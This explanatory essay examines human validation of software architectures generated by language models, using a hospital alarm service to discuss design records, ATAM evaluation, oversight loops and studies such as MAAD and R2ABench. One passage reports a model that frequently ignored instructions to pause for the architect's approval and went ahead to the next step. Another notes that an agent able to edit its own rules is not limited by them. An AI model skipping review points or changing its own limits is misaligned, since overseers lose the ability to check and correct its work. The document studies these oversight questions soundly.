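# Human validation of software architecture generated by language models

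## What does a software architect decide, and what does validating a generated design involve?

Software architecture is the main structure of a software system: its components, what each one does, how they connect, and the decisions that are hard to reverse once people have built on them. A software architect makes these decisions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Requirements and Architecture*, describe the job as interpreting what stakeholders want, exploring alternatives, and justifying a choice under technical and organisational limits. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in the system, from the customer to the maintenance staff. Architects use diagrams to communicate their choice, but they also talk a good deal with stakeholders and the teams who write the code.

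Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now turn written requirements into a design of this kind for all or part of a system. How far anyone should rely on a generated architecture depends on which kinds of decisions it contains and what it takes to check them. A hospital alarm service is a small enough example to illustrate both the decisions and the checking.

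### The alarm service

Heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators sound an alarm when something goes wrong, but often the alarm is only a noise in the patient's room. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, a 2018 article on how nurses deal with alarms, describes the work that follows: finding out which patient's alarm it is and which nurse is responsible, dropping another task, walking to the room and reading the display. Some hospitals have therefore bought systems that also send the alarm to a nurse's phone.

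Suppose a hospital wants such a service. It begins with a requirements specification, a document that lists what the system must do, usually in sentences built around the word "shall". Four of its entries might be:

- The service shall alert the assigned nurse's phone within ten seconds of a critical alarm.
- If nobody responds within 20 seconds, the service shall alert the nursing station.
- Only the assigned nurse shall be able to open an alarm, because it contains patient data.
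- The opened alarm shall show the bed number in large type.

The 20-second rule comes from a real ward system described in *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* (2022). That system also uses the nurses' schedule to send each nurse alarms only from her own patients.

Some of these entries matter far more to the architect than others. A developer can change the size of the type in an afternoon, but the ten-second deadline is an architecturally significant requirement because it limits which components the service can have, where they run and how they communicate. A common test comes from Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), which defines architecturally significant decisions as those that affect a system's structure, non-functional characteristics, dependencies, interfaces or construction techniques.

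A plausible design has four components. A gateway receives signals from monitors of different makes and translates them into one format. A filter holds back signals that are probably false. A router looks up the responsible nurse in a staff list copied from the scheduling system. A notifier sends the alert to her phone and starts the 20-second timer. Hospitals already use parts like these. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) recommends a dedicated alert router that sends life-critical events straight to staff phones and escalates them on a timer.

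In designing the filter, the architect has to trade off quality attributes, which are properties such as speed, security, safety or ease of change, as distinct from the functions a system performs. When a patient rolls over and a sensor slips, the monitor may raise an alarm that would have cleared by itself in a few seconds. If the filter waits before passing signals on, fewer false alarms reach the nurse, but real alerts arrive later. Suppose that in the worst case the gateway needs one second, the router one second, and the notifier and the wireless network four seconds between them. With a wait of *w* seconds, the alert arrives after 6 + *w* seconds, so the deadline is met only if *w* is four or less. A wait of six seconds would catch more false alarms but miss the deadline. The 2026 review recommends delaying only alarms that are not critical, which protects the deadline but lets false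 critical alarms through.

The length of the wait matters a great deal, but it is easy to change because it is one number in a settings file. The location of the router is much harder to change. The hospital could run one router on a central server or put a small machine on every ward. A central router is easier to maintain, but a single fault can stop alarms from reaching staff on every ward. Upgrades can do the same. *Remote Monitoring of Sustained Low-Efficiency Dialysis (SLED) Machines in Intensive Care Unit* (2022) reports that server migrations can interrupt a real alarm system for dialysis machines, and that staff make rounds more often during planned interruptions. A hospital that chose the central router and regretted it two years later would have to buy machines for every ward, reconnect the gateways, find a way to keep several copies of the staff list consistent, and test the whole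 service again.

### How architects write a design down

A single diagram can't show all of this. A common solution is software engineer Philippe Kruchten's "4+1" view model, which Li and colleagues use for the designs their tool generates. For the alarm service, the logical view would show the four components and their duties. The process view would show what runs at the same time, and where alarms queue when several monitors go off together. The development view would show how the code is divided into modules, and the physical view would show what runs on each machine. The "+1" is a set of scenarios, such as a cardiac arrest at three in the morning, that the architect traces through all four views to check that they agree. For example, moving the router to a central server looks like a small edit to the physical view, but its effect on the ten-second deadline appears in the process view.

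Views show what the architect chose. The design rationale consists of the reasons for the choice, including the alternatives rejected, and teams easily lose it. Cognitect's article describes a developer who joins a project late and finds a puzzling decision. Without the reasons, she can accept or reverse it blindly, and reversing it may destroy something the decision protected, such as a performance requirement that nobody has tested yet. The article proposes the architecture decision record (ADR), a text file of one or two pages that covers a single decision. Michael Nygard coined the term in that 2011 article, according to *Architecture Decision Record*, a later guide to the format. An ADR for the router might contain the following.

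| Part of the record | Entry for the alarm service |
|---|---|
| Title | ADR 4: One central alarm router |
| Context | Six wards need critical alarms within ten seconds. Two IT staff work at night. The wards have no room for servers. |
| Decision | We will run one router on the hospital's central server, with a standby copy. |
| Status | Accepted |
| Consequences | IT staff maintain two machines in one place, not one on each of six wards. A network failure cuts off all six wards at once, so every monitor must still sound in the room. |

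The context section is meant to be neutral, and the consequences section must include unwelcome ones. If the team later changes the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. Nygard's five-part format has no dedicated section for rejected alternatives. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026) judge the format less expressive than fuller templates for decisions of medium or high complexity.

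### Testing a design before anyone builds it

Architects can't run a design that exists only on paper, so they test it by argument. The best-known procedure is the nine-step Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), set out in *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. An evaluation team explains the method, the project manager presents the business goals, and the architect presents the design and names its main approaches. The evaluators then work with the architect and the project leader on a "utility tree", which breaks the general goal of a good system into quality attributes, and then into scenarios specific enough to test the design against. They grade each scenario high, medium or low, once for its importance and once for how difficult it seems to achieve. The team analyses the design against the most important scenarios.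 A wider group of stakeholders then brainstorms more scenarios and votes on them. The team analyses the design again, using the scenarios with the most votes as test cases, and reports its findings.

Kazman and colleagues use three types of scenario. Use case scenarios describe ordinary operation, such as a monitor detecting a dangerous rhythm and the nurse's phone ringing within ten seconds. Growth scenarios describe expected changes, such as the hospital opening two more wards and the system still meeting the ten-second deadline. Exploratory scenarios stress the design until it breaks, such as by having the central server fail in the middle of a shift.

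Most of the work is answering the questions that a scenario prompts. *ATAM* gives the example of a car whose doors must unlock within one second of the correct key sequence, and its questions apply almost unchanged to the ward. Is the deadline hard? What happens if the service misses it? Which components take part in the response, how long does each one need, and do they share a processor? What if several alarms arrive in quick succession? Such a burst could invalidate the arithmetic above, since the one second allowed for the router may be enough only when the queue is empty.

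The ATAM analysis produces a list of risks, which are important decisions that nobody has made yet or whose consequences nobody fully understands. It also identifies sensitivity points, which are parameters that strongly affect some quality attribute. A parameter that affects two attributes differently is a trade-off point, such as the filter's wait, which affects speed and false alarms. The method identifies where closer analysis is needed and does not try to predict exact response times, because nobody has enough information to do so at this stage.

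A language model can draft much of this material, and the tool that Li and colleagues built produces an evaluation report modelled on ATAM. They treat the report as preliminary analysis, not a substitute for a stakeholder workshop. Their caution makes sense because the utility tree mostly records what the architect and the project leader already had in mind, while the brainstorming session brings in people who know things that neither of them does.

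### Verification, validation and sign-off

Verification means checking a design against its written requirements, while validation means checking that it suits the real need, including needs that nobody wrote down. In 1984 the engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. NASA makes the same distinction in its systems engineering guidance, where verification means proving that a product meets each "shall" statement. Validation means showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment, under realistic or simulated conditions and with typical users in mind. NASA's engineers can validate a model long before the product exists, and NASA urges them to do so early, while a change of direction is still affordable.

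The alarm service can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose a model generates a design from the four requirements. To satisfy the privacy rule, the design requires the assigned nurse's fingerprint to open any alarm. In testing, it meets all four requirements: alerts reach the phone in six seconds, unanswered ones reach the nursing station 20 seconds later, no one else can open them, and the bed number is large.

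The service then goes into use on a ward. The 2022 article on the smart patient care system mentions that nurses there habitually hand their work phones to a colleague before a task that needs unbroken concentration. Under the generated design, the colleague hears the phone ring but cannot open the alarm or see which bed it came from. Twenty seconds later the alarm sounds at the nursing station, which may be empty at night. The article suggests instead that nurses formally transfer their patients to a colleague in the app, which the real system did not allow at the time. This would change the alarm service's architecture, because the router could no longer rely on a copied staff list. It would need live updates from the phones and a rule for handling lost updates.

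The nurses' habit is an example of tacit knowledge, which people use in their work without having written it down. Architects depend on a lot of it. InfoQ's *Where Architects Sit in the Era of AI*, an essay by participants in an architect training programme, gives the examples of communication patterns, office politics and the available talent, any of which may settle how a team should divide a system. The essay overstates the problem when it adds "none of which an AI can infer", because a team can write such facts down and give them to the model. Van Heesch and colleagues hold that delegating work to an AI agent effectively requires this. A model trained on a wide range of medical texts might also mention the phone habit unprompted, since it appears in a published article. The harder problem is that people cannot list everything they have left unwritten, and somebody from this particular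 ward still has to confirm any habit a model guesses. Validation therefore tends to involve showing the design, or a mock-up of it, to the people who will work with it.

Sign-off is also a separate act, in which a named person formally approves the design and takes responsibility for that decision. A manager can sign off on a design that nobody has validated, and even a thorough validation can end without anyone taking responsibility. Some fields have rules about who must be involved. In England, a standard for health software requires manufacturers to appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

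### In, on and out of the loop

In late 2026 software teams can delegate much more than drafting documents. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. *the coming loop*, a programmer's essay from June 2026, describes how the model calls a tool, takes in the result, reads and edits files, runs tests, and continues until it produces an answer. Programmers now often add an outer loop that keeps the task going after the model would have stopped. Van Heesch and colleagues say that agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot can propose, implement and modify architecture decisions. An agent could choose the central router, write its code and measure its speed with simulated monitors before an architect had reviewed any of the work.

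Three terms usually describe the architect's role in relation to such an agent. An architect in the loop approves each decision. The agent may propose the central router and draft ADR 4, but nothing proceeds until the architect agrees. An architect on the loop sets limits in advance, watches, and steps in when needed. She might rule that no critical alarm may pass through the filter, let the agent design the rest, and look again only when a check fails. An architect out of the loop takes no part. For example, a ward manager might ask an agent for an alarm service and install what it builds.

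Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes the first two positions by what people do when they dislike the result. People in the loop correct the result itself, while people on the loop change the specifications, checks and instructions that produced it, which programmers call the agent's harness. Morris prefers working on the loop because agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who insists on reading everything becomes a bottleneck. InfoQ's contributors would match the position to the stakes, with architects in the loop for rare, high-impact choices such as a major platform, and out of the loop for frequent, low-impact ones such as adding server capacity when traffic rises.

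This scale runs from "assist", where the tool drafts and compares while the architect decides everything, to "replace", where the tool decides and no architect is involved. The scale measures who decides, not how much work the tool does. An agent that writes every line of the alarm service is still assisting if an architect has considered where the router runs and could have rejected that choice. A team can also take several positions at once, for example if an architect approves the router while an agent adjusts the filter's wait within fixed limits. Even with nobody in the loop, people keep what Morris calls the "why loop", because they are the ones who want the result. The hospital would still want nurses to hear alarms in time, whoever or whatever had decided where the router runs.

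## How do automated tools turn requirements into an architecture?

The simplest method is to paste the requirements into a chatbot and ask for an architecture. *From Requirements to Architecture* (Eisenreich, 2025), a doctoral research proposal, reports that this does not produce good designs. It reports that asking the model which established styles or patterns would suit the requirements works much better, but gives no figures. Most tools go further and split the job into smaller ones, saving each result as a document that the next step can use.

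The tools differ in whether they stop between steps. Li and colleagues' tool, MAAD (Multi-Agent Architecture Design), passes drafts from one language model to another without stopping. In LLM-assisted Attribute-Driven Design, the model is supposed to stop after every step so an architect can correct it.

### MAAD's four agents

MAAD starts from a requirements specification like the one for the alarm service, and four agents work on it in turn. Each agent is a language model with a role, written instructions and access to certain documents. The same model can play all four roles.

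| Agent | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The specification; lessons stored from earlier projects | Lists of functional, non-functional and architecturally significant requirements |
| Modeler | The Analyst's lists; passages from reference texts; stored lessons | Ten kinds of diagram covering the "4+1" views; a summary of trade-offs |
| Designer | The lists and diagrams; passages from reference texts; stored lessons | An architecture document with interfaces, data formats, deployment settings and design rationale |
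| Evaluator | Each draft as it appears; at the end, the specification and all the other documents | Comments on each draft; a report on mismatches with the requirements; a preliminary evaluation in the style of ATAM |

The Analyst sorts the requirements into functions and quality attributes, then picks out the architecturally significant ones, such as the alarm service's ten-second deadline, from both lists. For each of these, it must record which part of the design is affected, which quality attributes are at stake, and which other requirements conflict with it. The Evaluator then uses a checklist to verify that each requirement covers only one thing, can be measured and tested, and doesn't contradict another. It writes its objections to a structured file with the number of the requirement, the severity of the problem and a suggested fix, and the Analyst changes only the requirements in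 that file.

When two requirements conflict, the Analyst marks the old entries as deprecated and writes a reconciled replacement. Suppose the hospital's security office wants only the assigned nurse to be able to open an alarm, while the ward manager wants any nearby nurse to have access. The hospital needs to settle this disagreement, but MAAD can write its own compromise and base every later diagram on it. The deprecated entries stay in the list, so a careful reader can find the change. Li and colleagues recommend that stakeholders confirm the requirements and their priorities, but the agents can finish without that confirmation.

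The Modeler chooses architectural patterns, standard arrangements such as layers or small independent services, and draws the views in PlantUML, a text notation that a program can check for errors and turn into pictures. Where the specification is ambiguous, the Modeler adds a numbered assumption to the diagram's notes for a person to review later. For the alarm service, a useful assumption would be "The staff list is always up to date", if the model detected that its design depended on it.

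The Designer turns all this into a document for developers and operations staff. An important part is a traceability table, which links each requirement to the relevant components, diagrams and files, and to the reason for the decision. The Designer also has to compare several technologies before recommending one, so the document should include the rejected alternatives, which Nygard's ADR format has no section for.

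### Retrieval, memory and the review cycle

Before the Modeler and the Designer write anything, MAAD searches a small library of architecture standards and textbooks for the three passages closest in meaning to the agent's task. It compares meanings by representing each passage as a list of numbers, which are similar for passages on similar subjects. MAAD then adds the three passages to the agent's instructions. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Li and colleagues chose three passages after pilot runs, to balance useful context against clutter.

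MAAD also has three kinds of memory. Working memory holds the current draft, the Evaluator's comments and the number of the revision round. Episodic memory records each task's requirement, first attempt, criticism and accepted revision. Semantic memory holds general lessons drawn from those records for use in later projects. In Li and colleagues' example, a first draft lets a screen-handling component read the database directly, and the Evaluator objects that this breaks an access rule. The revision puts a service between the two. Semantic memory then stores the general lesson, which is to keep public-facing components away from the data when access rules are strict. MAAD stores this lesson because the Evaluator accepted the revision, without anyone having built the system and found that it worked, so a bad lesson could spread from project to project in the same way.

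After each draft, the agent revises only the parts that the Evaluator flagged. It revises the diagrams until they pass or have gone through three rounds, so a draft can move on with unresolved objections. No person takes part between rounds. Li and colleagues warn that completing the loop is not evidence that the running system will have the required quality attributes. The loop is mostly verification. The Evaluator might well detect that no component in the alarm service starts the 20-second timer, but it can't establish whether the design suits the ward without the nurses' input, which it has no way to get.

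### Pausing for the architect

Human architects already used a method called Attribute-Driven Design (ADD). The architect picks the most important requirements, chooses a part of the system to refine, and selects known solutions. The architect turns these into components with defined responsibilities and interfaces, records the decisions, and checks whether the design now meets the goal, then repeats the cycle with the next requirements.

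In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 follow this method. They gave it a written description of the steps, a description of an architect's role and a ranked list of requirements. They supplied the steps because models that had to recall them from training tended to make some up. The model planned a series of iterations and then worked through them, updating a single architecture document as it went. It was instructed to wait for the architect's review after each step.

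Cervantes and colleagues' test on a concert ticketing system shows the kinds of problems an architect can catch at these pauses. The model designed elaborate user records, although the cloud provider's login service would handle most of that work. It used layers in several components, then switched to a different style late in the design. It also proposed a service mesh, which is extra infrastructure for managing traffic between services. When the architect questioned the complexity, the model's revised answer was that a simpler gateway would be enough. An architect has to know enough to ask that question, and the researchers worry that less experienced architects would accept the first answer.

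The pauses were unreliable because they existed only as an instruction in the prompt, and the model frequently did not stop. An architect could think the model was waiting for her approval and find that it had already finished the next step. A separate program that withheld the next instruction until she approved would be more reliable.

Two experienced architects from one company then assessed the ticketing design in a 90-minute meeting. Of eight requirements, they agreed that the design fully met two and partly met four. They disagreed on one, with one architect answering "yes" and the other "partial". Both rejected how the design handled the last, recovery from failure, because it made a component inside the payment service responsible for switching to a backup region, which is a job for the system as a whole.

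This result gives little evidence of how much an architect's corrections improve a design, because Cervantes and colleagues deliberately approved most of what the model proposed, to see what it would produce with little help. They believe that careful review would have given a better design, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They did test the value of the method by removing the ADD description and the iteration plan. The same model then produced less detailed designs for a hotel pricing system, and two of the three designs pushed prices to outside systems that were meant to fetch the prices themselves.

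### Counting mismatches in 2025

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAAD*, tested an earlier version of their tool, which had no memory, on the specification for a web game that teaches fractions to sixth-grade pupils. They measured the result with a simple ratio:

mismatch rate = number of mismatches / number of requirements

The design had six mismatches (a rate of 0.188) with GPT-4o as the underlying model and ten (0.313) with DeepSeek-R1. Both rates imply a total of 32 requirements, which matches the 21 functional and 11 non-functional ones the Analyst had extracted. The design also had six mismatches with Llama 3.3, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1.

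GPT-4o's design had six mismatches whether or not the model was given passages from two editions of the textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*, though the problems differed. With the passages, the problems included reliance on the obsolete Adobe Flash and a lack of real-time scoring. Without them, they included inconsistent input methods and vague security requirements that no component addressed. Li and colleagues suggest that the model already had general knowledge of architecture but lacked knowledge of educational software.

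The test was weak even in 2025. It covered a single specification, and the tool's own Evaluator counted the mismatches. Changing the underlying model apparently changed the Evaluator too, so DeepSeek-R1's ten mismatches could mean a worse design or a stricter check. The tool also produced the list of requirements used as the denominator, so any requirement its Analyst misses is left out of the calculation. When the 2026 version processed the same game, the Analyst extracted 33 requirements, 23 functional and 10 non-functional. The ratio also gives a missing security mechanism the same weight as an inconsistent input method.

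The 2025 article overstates the gap between the models by calling it a "66% drop in requirements alignment". The number of mismatches rose by two thirds, but if each mismatch concerns a different requirement, the number of requirements without a mismatch fell from 26 to 22, or by about 15%.

### The 2026 comparison with MetaGPT

For the newer version, Li and colleagues used ten specifications, including the fraction game, satellite control and reversible motorway lanes. They compared MAAD with MetaGPT, a general-purpose system whose agents play a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer. Both ran on Qwen3.5.

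MetaGPT can start from a one-line request, so it has to fill in many details, and it did so even when given a full specification. For the fraction game, it added requirements such as letting pupils track their progress and teachers update the questions independently. Li and colleagues count these as invented requirements. The distinction between invented and extracted requirements is not always clear, since they also list performance tracking among the functions that MAAD extracted from the same specification. An added requirement may be a good guess at what teachers need or a feature that nobody wants. Someone has to ask the teachers, which is less likely to happen if the addition looks like every other entry in the list.

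The comparison relied on structural metrics, which a program can calculate from the diagrams. Coupling is the average number of dependencies per component:

coupling = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of components, *d*₁ is the number of other components that the first one depends on, and so on. Architects usually want low coupling, because a change to one component then affects fewer others. In the alarm service, the gateway depends on the filter, the filter on the router, and the router on the notifier, which depends on nothing. Three dependencies among four components give a coupling of 0.75.

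Suppose the architect fixes the handover problem. She makes the staff list a separate component that accepts live updates from the phones, and adds a log of who received and opened each alarm. The router now depends on the notifier, the staff list and the log, and the notifier depends on the log. A lazy designer could instead merge the filter, router and notifier into one "alarm handler".

| Design | Dependencies | Components | Coupling |
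|---|---|---|---|
| Original four components | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Separate staff list and log | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Gateway and one "alarm handler" | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The scores rank the vaguest design best and the improved design worst. A design with only one box, labeled "alarm system", would score zero, which is the best possible score.

On the ten specifications, MAAD's average coupling was slightly lower than MetaGPT's, at 1.77 compared with 1.87. It was lower in six cases and higher in four. The gap in cohesion was larger, at 0.69 for MAAD and 0.36 for MetaGPT. Cohesion measures how closely the parts of a component belong together, as the share of its pairs of operations that use some of the same data. MAAD scored higher in seven cases and lower in two, with one tie. MAAD's diagrams also defined interface operations, while MetaGPT's defined none in any of the ten cases. Without those definitions,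 two teams cannot build the router and the notifier separately, because they don't know what each component will offer the other.

Li and colleagues ran MAAD on GPT-5.2 with and without retrieval from the reference library. Average coupling barely changed, from 2.16 without the library to 2.13 with it, rising in five of the ten cases and falling in four. Cohesion fell from 0.64 to 0.50 and was lower in eight cases. In the fraction game, retrieval led the model to label each component's role and add a layer between the game's controller and its services. Li and colleagues think cohesion fell because duties were spread over more specialised components. Whether the extra layer is worth having depends on how people will use and change the game, which the metrics don't measure.

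### Why a thin design can score well

Li and colleagues also ran MAAD on four models, and the scores were almost the reverse of what might be expected. Llama 3.3 had the lowest average coupling, at 1.21, and the highest cohesion, at 0.98. GPT-5.2 had the highest coupling and the lowest cohesion.

The diagrams for the fraction game show why. Llama 3.3 drew four generic classes (bundles of data and the operations on it): "User", "Admin", "Game" and "Question". Their operations were trivial, and nothing in them concerned fractions. GPT-5.2 drew separate classes for the storyline, the game's physics, the administrator's login, the audit log and the question files, and linked them to numbered requirements. A design with more parts has more connections to count. Li and colleagues conclude that low scores of this kind should not count as better modularity, since a model can get them by leaving things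 out.

More metrics would help expose thin designs, but they would not establish that a design is fit for its purpose. Coupling and cohesion depend only on what is in the diagram. If someone relabelled the alarm service's gateway, filter, router and notifier as parts of a parcel warehouse, every structural score would stay the same. Fitness depends on the ward, its nurses and its deadline, none of which these scores take into account. Li and colleagues accept this limit and also interviewed six practitioners, who regarded the output as useful first drafts.

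### Wider tests of generated designs

Early studies rarely tested their designs rigorously. In *Generative AI for Software Architecture. Applications, Trends, Challenges, and Future Directions*, Esposito, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 academic and industry sources. Forty-three reported no architectural method for validating the model's output, and one of the other three used the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM). Some of the 43 may have run other kinds of test, and not all of them generated designs. In *Software Architecture Meets LLMs*, Schmid, Hey and colleagues (2025) looked at a narrower set of research papers and found more evaluation, but five of the 14 studies they assessed had no baseline for comparison, and only one ran a controlled experiment.

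Most benchmarks still check whether generated code works, according to *ArchBench* (Adnan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group at Beihang University, introduces an exception called R2ABench. It contains 68 projects, 17 from graduate courses and 51 from GitHub, each with a requirements specification and an architecture drawn by people. The group tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models, which newer models have since overtaken. It ran each model with a direct prompt and within three agent frameworks.

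The models were much better at naming components than at connecting them. They recovered 67% to 85% of the components in the human design, depending on the set-up. The group scored the connections from 0 to 1, combining the share of the model's links that were in the human design with the share of the human design's links that the model found. No set-up scored above 0.18, and extra links were the most common structural error. A comparable mistake in the alarm service would be to name all four components correctly but connect the gateway directly to the nurses' phones, bypassing the filter and the staff list.

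The score is too harsh because each project has only one reference design, and a different set of links may work just as well. The group therefore used a language model to rate the designs on qualities such as completeness and traceability. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 272 designs on a five-point scale, and the model's scores were within one point of theirs about 73% of the time. The set-up with the best link score produced a valid diagram for only 54% of projects, and its designs scored well below GPT-5's for completeness and traceability.

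The benchmark also gives reason to doubt that dividing the work among agents improves the design. It tested a version of MetaGPT with an analyst, an architect, a reviewer and a refiner, an arrangement similar to MAAD's. With GPT-5, this version recovered 83% of the components, against 79% for a direct prompt, but its completeness rating was lower, at 3.25 out of five against 3.87. MAAD might do better because it has its own instructions, library and memory. But neither of its tests compared it with a direct prompt to the same model, so they don't show that four agents design better than one.

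No tool working only from the specification could have found some of the missing links. Li and colleagues at Beihang examined a sample of 233 links that the models had missed. The requirements at least partly implied 168 of them, so a better model could have found many of those. The other 65, or 28%, did not follow from the requirements at all, because they depended on something the original designers knew or decided that the specification left out.

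## What do architects say about being assisted or replaced?

Architects who have tried these tools mostly want them to draft designs and leave the decisions to people, mainly because designs depend on tacit knowledge. Architects are well placed to judge how they should work with the tools, but their preference doesn't establish whether a design is unsafe without their approval. They also have a stake in the answer, because the tools could replace them.

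### The MAAD interviews

Li and colleagues interviewed three practitioners for the 2025 version of MAAD. They describe the three as architects but don't give their job titles or years of experience. The interviewees read designs MAAD had generated from 11 real specifications. The article's first author then asked each of them three open-ended questions in a conversation lasting 35 to 50 minutes.

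All three interviewees found the tool useful, especially the Evaluator's mismatch reports. Comparing about thirty requirements with about ten diagrams by hand is slow, which helps explain the appeal. One interviewee (P1) added that a model can recall design knowledge faster and more fully than a person can.

They also had complaints. P2 said that the requirements analysis and documentation fell short of industrial standards. P1 noticed that the diagrams sometimes left out relationships between their parts, and that MAAD linked some requirements to quality attributes without a clear reason. Unjustified links can harm the design. If MAAD filed the alarm service's ten-second deadline under "maintainability", for example, the traceability table would still look complete, but the next agent might choose a structure that is easy to change but too slow.

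For the 2026 version, Li and colleagues interviewed six people and gave their backgrounds.

| Participant | Role | Experience | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Professor who has also worked on architecture in industry | 13 years | China |
| P2 | Associate professor who has also worked on architecture in industry | 11 years | China |
| P3 | Senior developer | 5 years | China |
| P4 | Senior developer | 8 years | China |
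| P5 | Professor who has also worked on architecture in industry | 27 years | Italy |
| P6 | Architect | 9 years | Singapore |

Only one of the six participants, P6, has the title of architect. Li and colleagues selected people for their experience of designing or reviewing architectures, which is reasonable, since many people who do this work have other titles. The participants looked at designs for ten specifications and compared them to the early drafts that teams produce in practice. P5 thought the designs' structure and detail met the usual standard for a first deliverable and in some respects exceeded it. This need not contradict P2's complaint in 2025, because the tool and its models had changed and a first deliverable is held to a lower standard than a finished industrial document.

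The interviewees described MAAD as an assistant. One of them, P6, saw human architects as gatekeepers who ensure that someone is accountable, that people can interpret the design, and that it suits the project, especially when the system is complex or safety-critical.

The two groups of interviewees probably overlap. The 2026 article contains a remark about tacit knowledge that matches one P1 made in 2025 word for word. Its discussion also reuses P1's remarks about mismatch reports and about architects preferring their own designs. Li and colleagues don't explain whether they spoke to the same people again or reused the old transcripts. There may be only six people across both rounds, so the interviews shouldn't be counted as nine independent opinions. If the researchers reused transcripts, some of the comments are about the older tool. P3 asked for a memory mechanism in 2025, and the 2026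 participants still recommend stronger memory, although the tool now has three kinds. This may be because some of their comments are about the older tool, or they may simply have wanted better memory.

The complaints about detail and unjustified links do not reappear in the 2026 article. The newer version may have fixed the unjustified links, because its Analyst must now record a reason for each architecturally significant requirement. The article does not report anyone checking whether those reasons are good.

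No one checked how many real problems the popular mismatch reports miss, either. The 2026 report listed no critical mismatches for the fraction game, which could mean that the design was sound or that the check was lenient. Li and colleagues did not test the check by planting known faults in a design. They write in their abstract that the Evaluator's reports "significantly reduce manual validation efforts", but they base this claim on the interviewees' impressions and leave measuring human review effort to future work.

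### Does this support "assist, don't replace"?

Li and colleagues concluded in 2025 that organisations should treat such tools as assistants whose output needs human validation, "especially in safety-critical domains". The interviews give this conclusion little support, though it may well be right.

One participant, P1, said that trust and explainability remain a problem for the output of all language models, especially in safety-critical domains. The article describes the participants in general as cautious but quotes only P1 on safety. It gives no example of an unsafe design and doesn't say whether P1 had worked on a safety-critical system.

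The article also cites P1's remark that "architects often favor their own solutions over those generated by LLMs" as a reason for human validation. But in the interview, P1 gave this as an example of bias in the people who evaluate designs, which is a reason to doubt the reviewers. An architect who prefers her own work may reject a sound generated design or replace it with a worse one, so the remark could also be used to argue for full automation. To show that validation is needed, researchers would have to count both the faults that reviewers catch and the good designs they wrongly reject.

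Tacit knowledge, which P1 called "a major obstacle" to automated design, is a better argument for human validation. It is a reason to consult the people who have that knowledge, such as nurses on a ward. An architect's approval adds little unless she has talked to them.

The 2026 interviews could have produced better evidence on safety. One of the ten specifications was for reversible motorway lanes, a system with barrier gates and several layers of interlocks. Li and colleagues call this system safety-critical but report no interviewee comments on its design.

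The process that the researchers recommend did change between the two articles. The introduction to the 2025 article describes a future in which architectures are produced "with minimal human oversight", which is hard to reconcile with its call for human validation. The 2026 introduction keeps the phrase, but the rest of the article narrows it by recommending that architects review the alternatives, reasons and risks before they accept a design.

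Li and colleagues propose four points of review. For the alarm service, the hospital would first settle the requirements, including who may open an alarm. The architect would then compare a central router with one on every ward. Next, nurses and network engineers would inspect the documents and the reported risks, perhaps with a prototype. Finally, the architect and the hospital would approve the design and any remaining risks. This advice is sensible and consistent with what P6 said. The researchers did not test it, so nobody knows how many faults the four reviews would catch or how much time they would take.

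### The EuroPLoP focus group

A larger group discussed the same questions in July 2026 at EuroPLoP, a conference in Irsee, Germany, for people who document reusable design solutions. Van Heesch and colleagues ran a 90-minute session with 22 participants, well above the usual six to 12 for a focus group.

Eighteen of them filled in a questionnaire, of whom twelve held academic posts and six worked in industry. Their median experience was 14 years in software development but only five in architecture. Five rated themselves proficient or expert as architects, while six placed themselves in the two beginner categories. Three used AI for nearly all their professional tasks, and five used it occasionally. They think about design a good deal, but as a group they are not veteran architects, and van Heesch and colleagues warn against treating them as typical of the profession.

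The most common and least controversial use of AI was writing documents, particularly architecture decision records (ADRs). Several participants said they write a detailed specification before involving an agent, because the agent fills the gaps in a short prompt with its own assumptions. One participant builds the first one or two features by hand so the agent has a style to copy. Agents that keep no memory between sessions can now also read ADRs to find out what the team has already decided.

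The group strongly agreed that humans should continue to make architectural decisions, be accountable for them, and write the rules that both people and agents must follow. The arguments for these three positions differ in strength.

Participants argued that the overall division of a system into components is a strategic decision, and that an AI doesn't know the team's skills or the company's goals and constraints. They thought an AI can prepare and compare options, but a person should choose. This is the tacit knowledge argument again, and participants were already writing some of that knowledge down for their agents.

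The case for human accountability doesn't depend on how well the AI designs, because no court can punish a model. One participant insisted that nobody should be able to say "the AI did it". Another, speaking as a lawyer, wanted one person "who is accountable and who I can punish". But accountability alone does not make a design safer, and participants doubted that one person could credibly answer for a very large system run by AI. They suggested instead that the AI's supplier could pay for damage, or that the company could employ enough people to oversee the system.

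One participant described a company document that "only humans can touch". It contains requirements, such as the use of a particular platform, that everyone must follow, including the agents. The participant's reason for the restriction was that the document must be short and precise, but a model can write that way too. A more persuasive reason is that an agent that can edit its own limits isn't really limited by them. Another participant said that people who build software by prompting alone, without considering its architecture, still end up with one, because "whoever did the harness, did the architecture". If so, an architect who writes the rules still decides a lot, even if she never sees the individual designs.

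The "consensus" may be weaker than the word suggests, because Van Heesch and colleagues don't report taking a vote. Nineteen of the 22 people contributed actively, and five later read and confirmed the findings. The discussion guide also included a part called "Tasks that remain fundamentally human", and people asked to list such tasks had less reason to argue that there might be none.

### Skills and understanding

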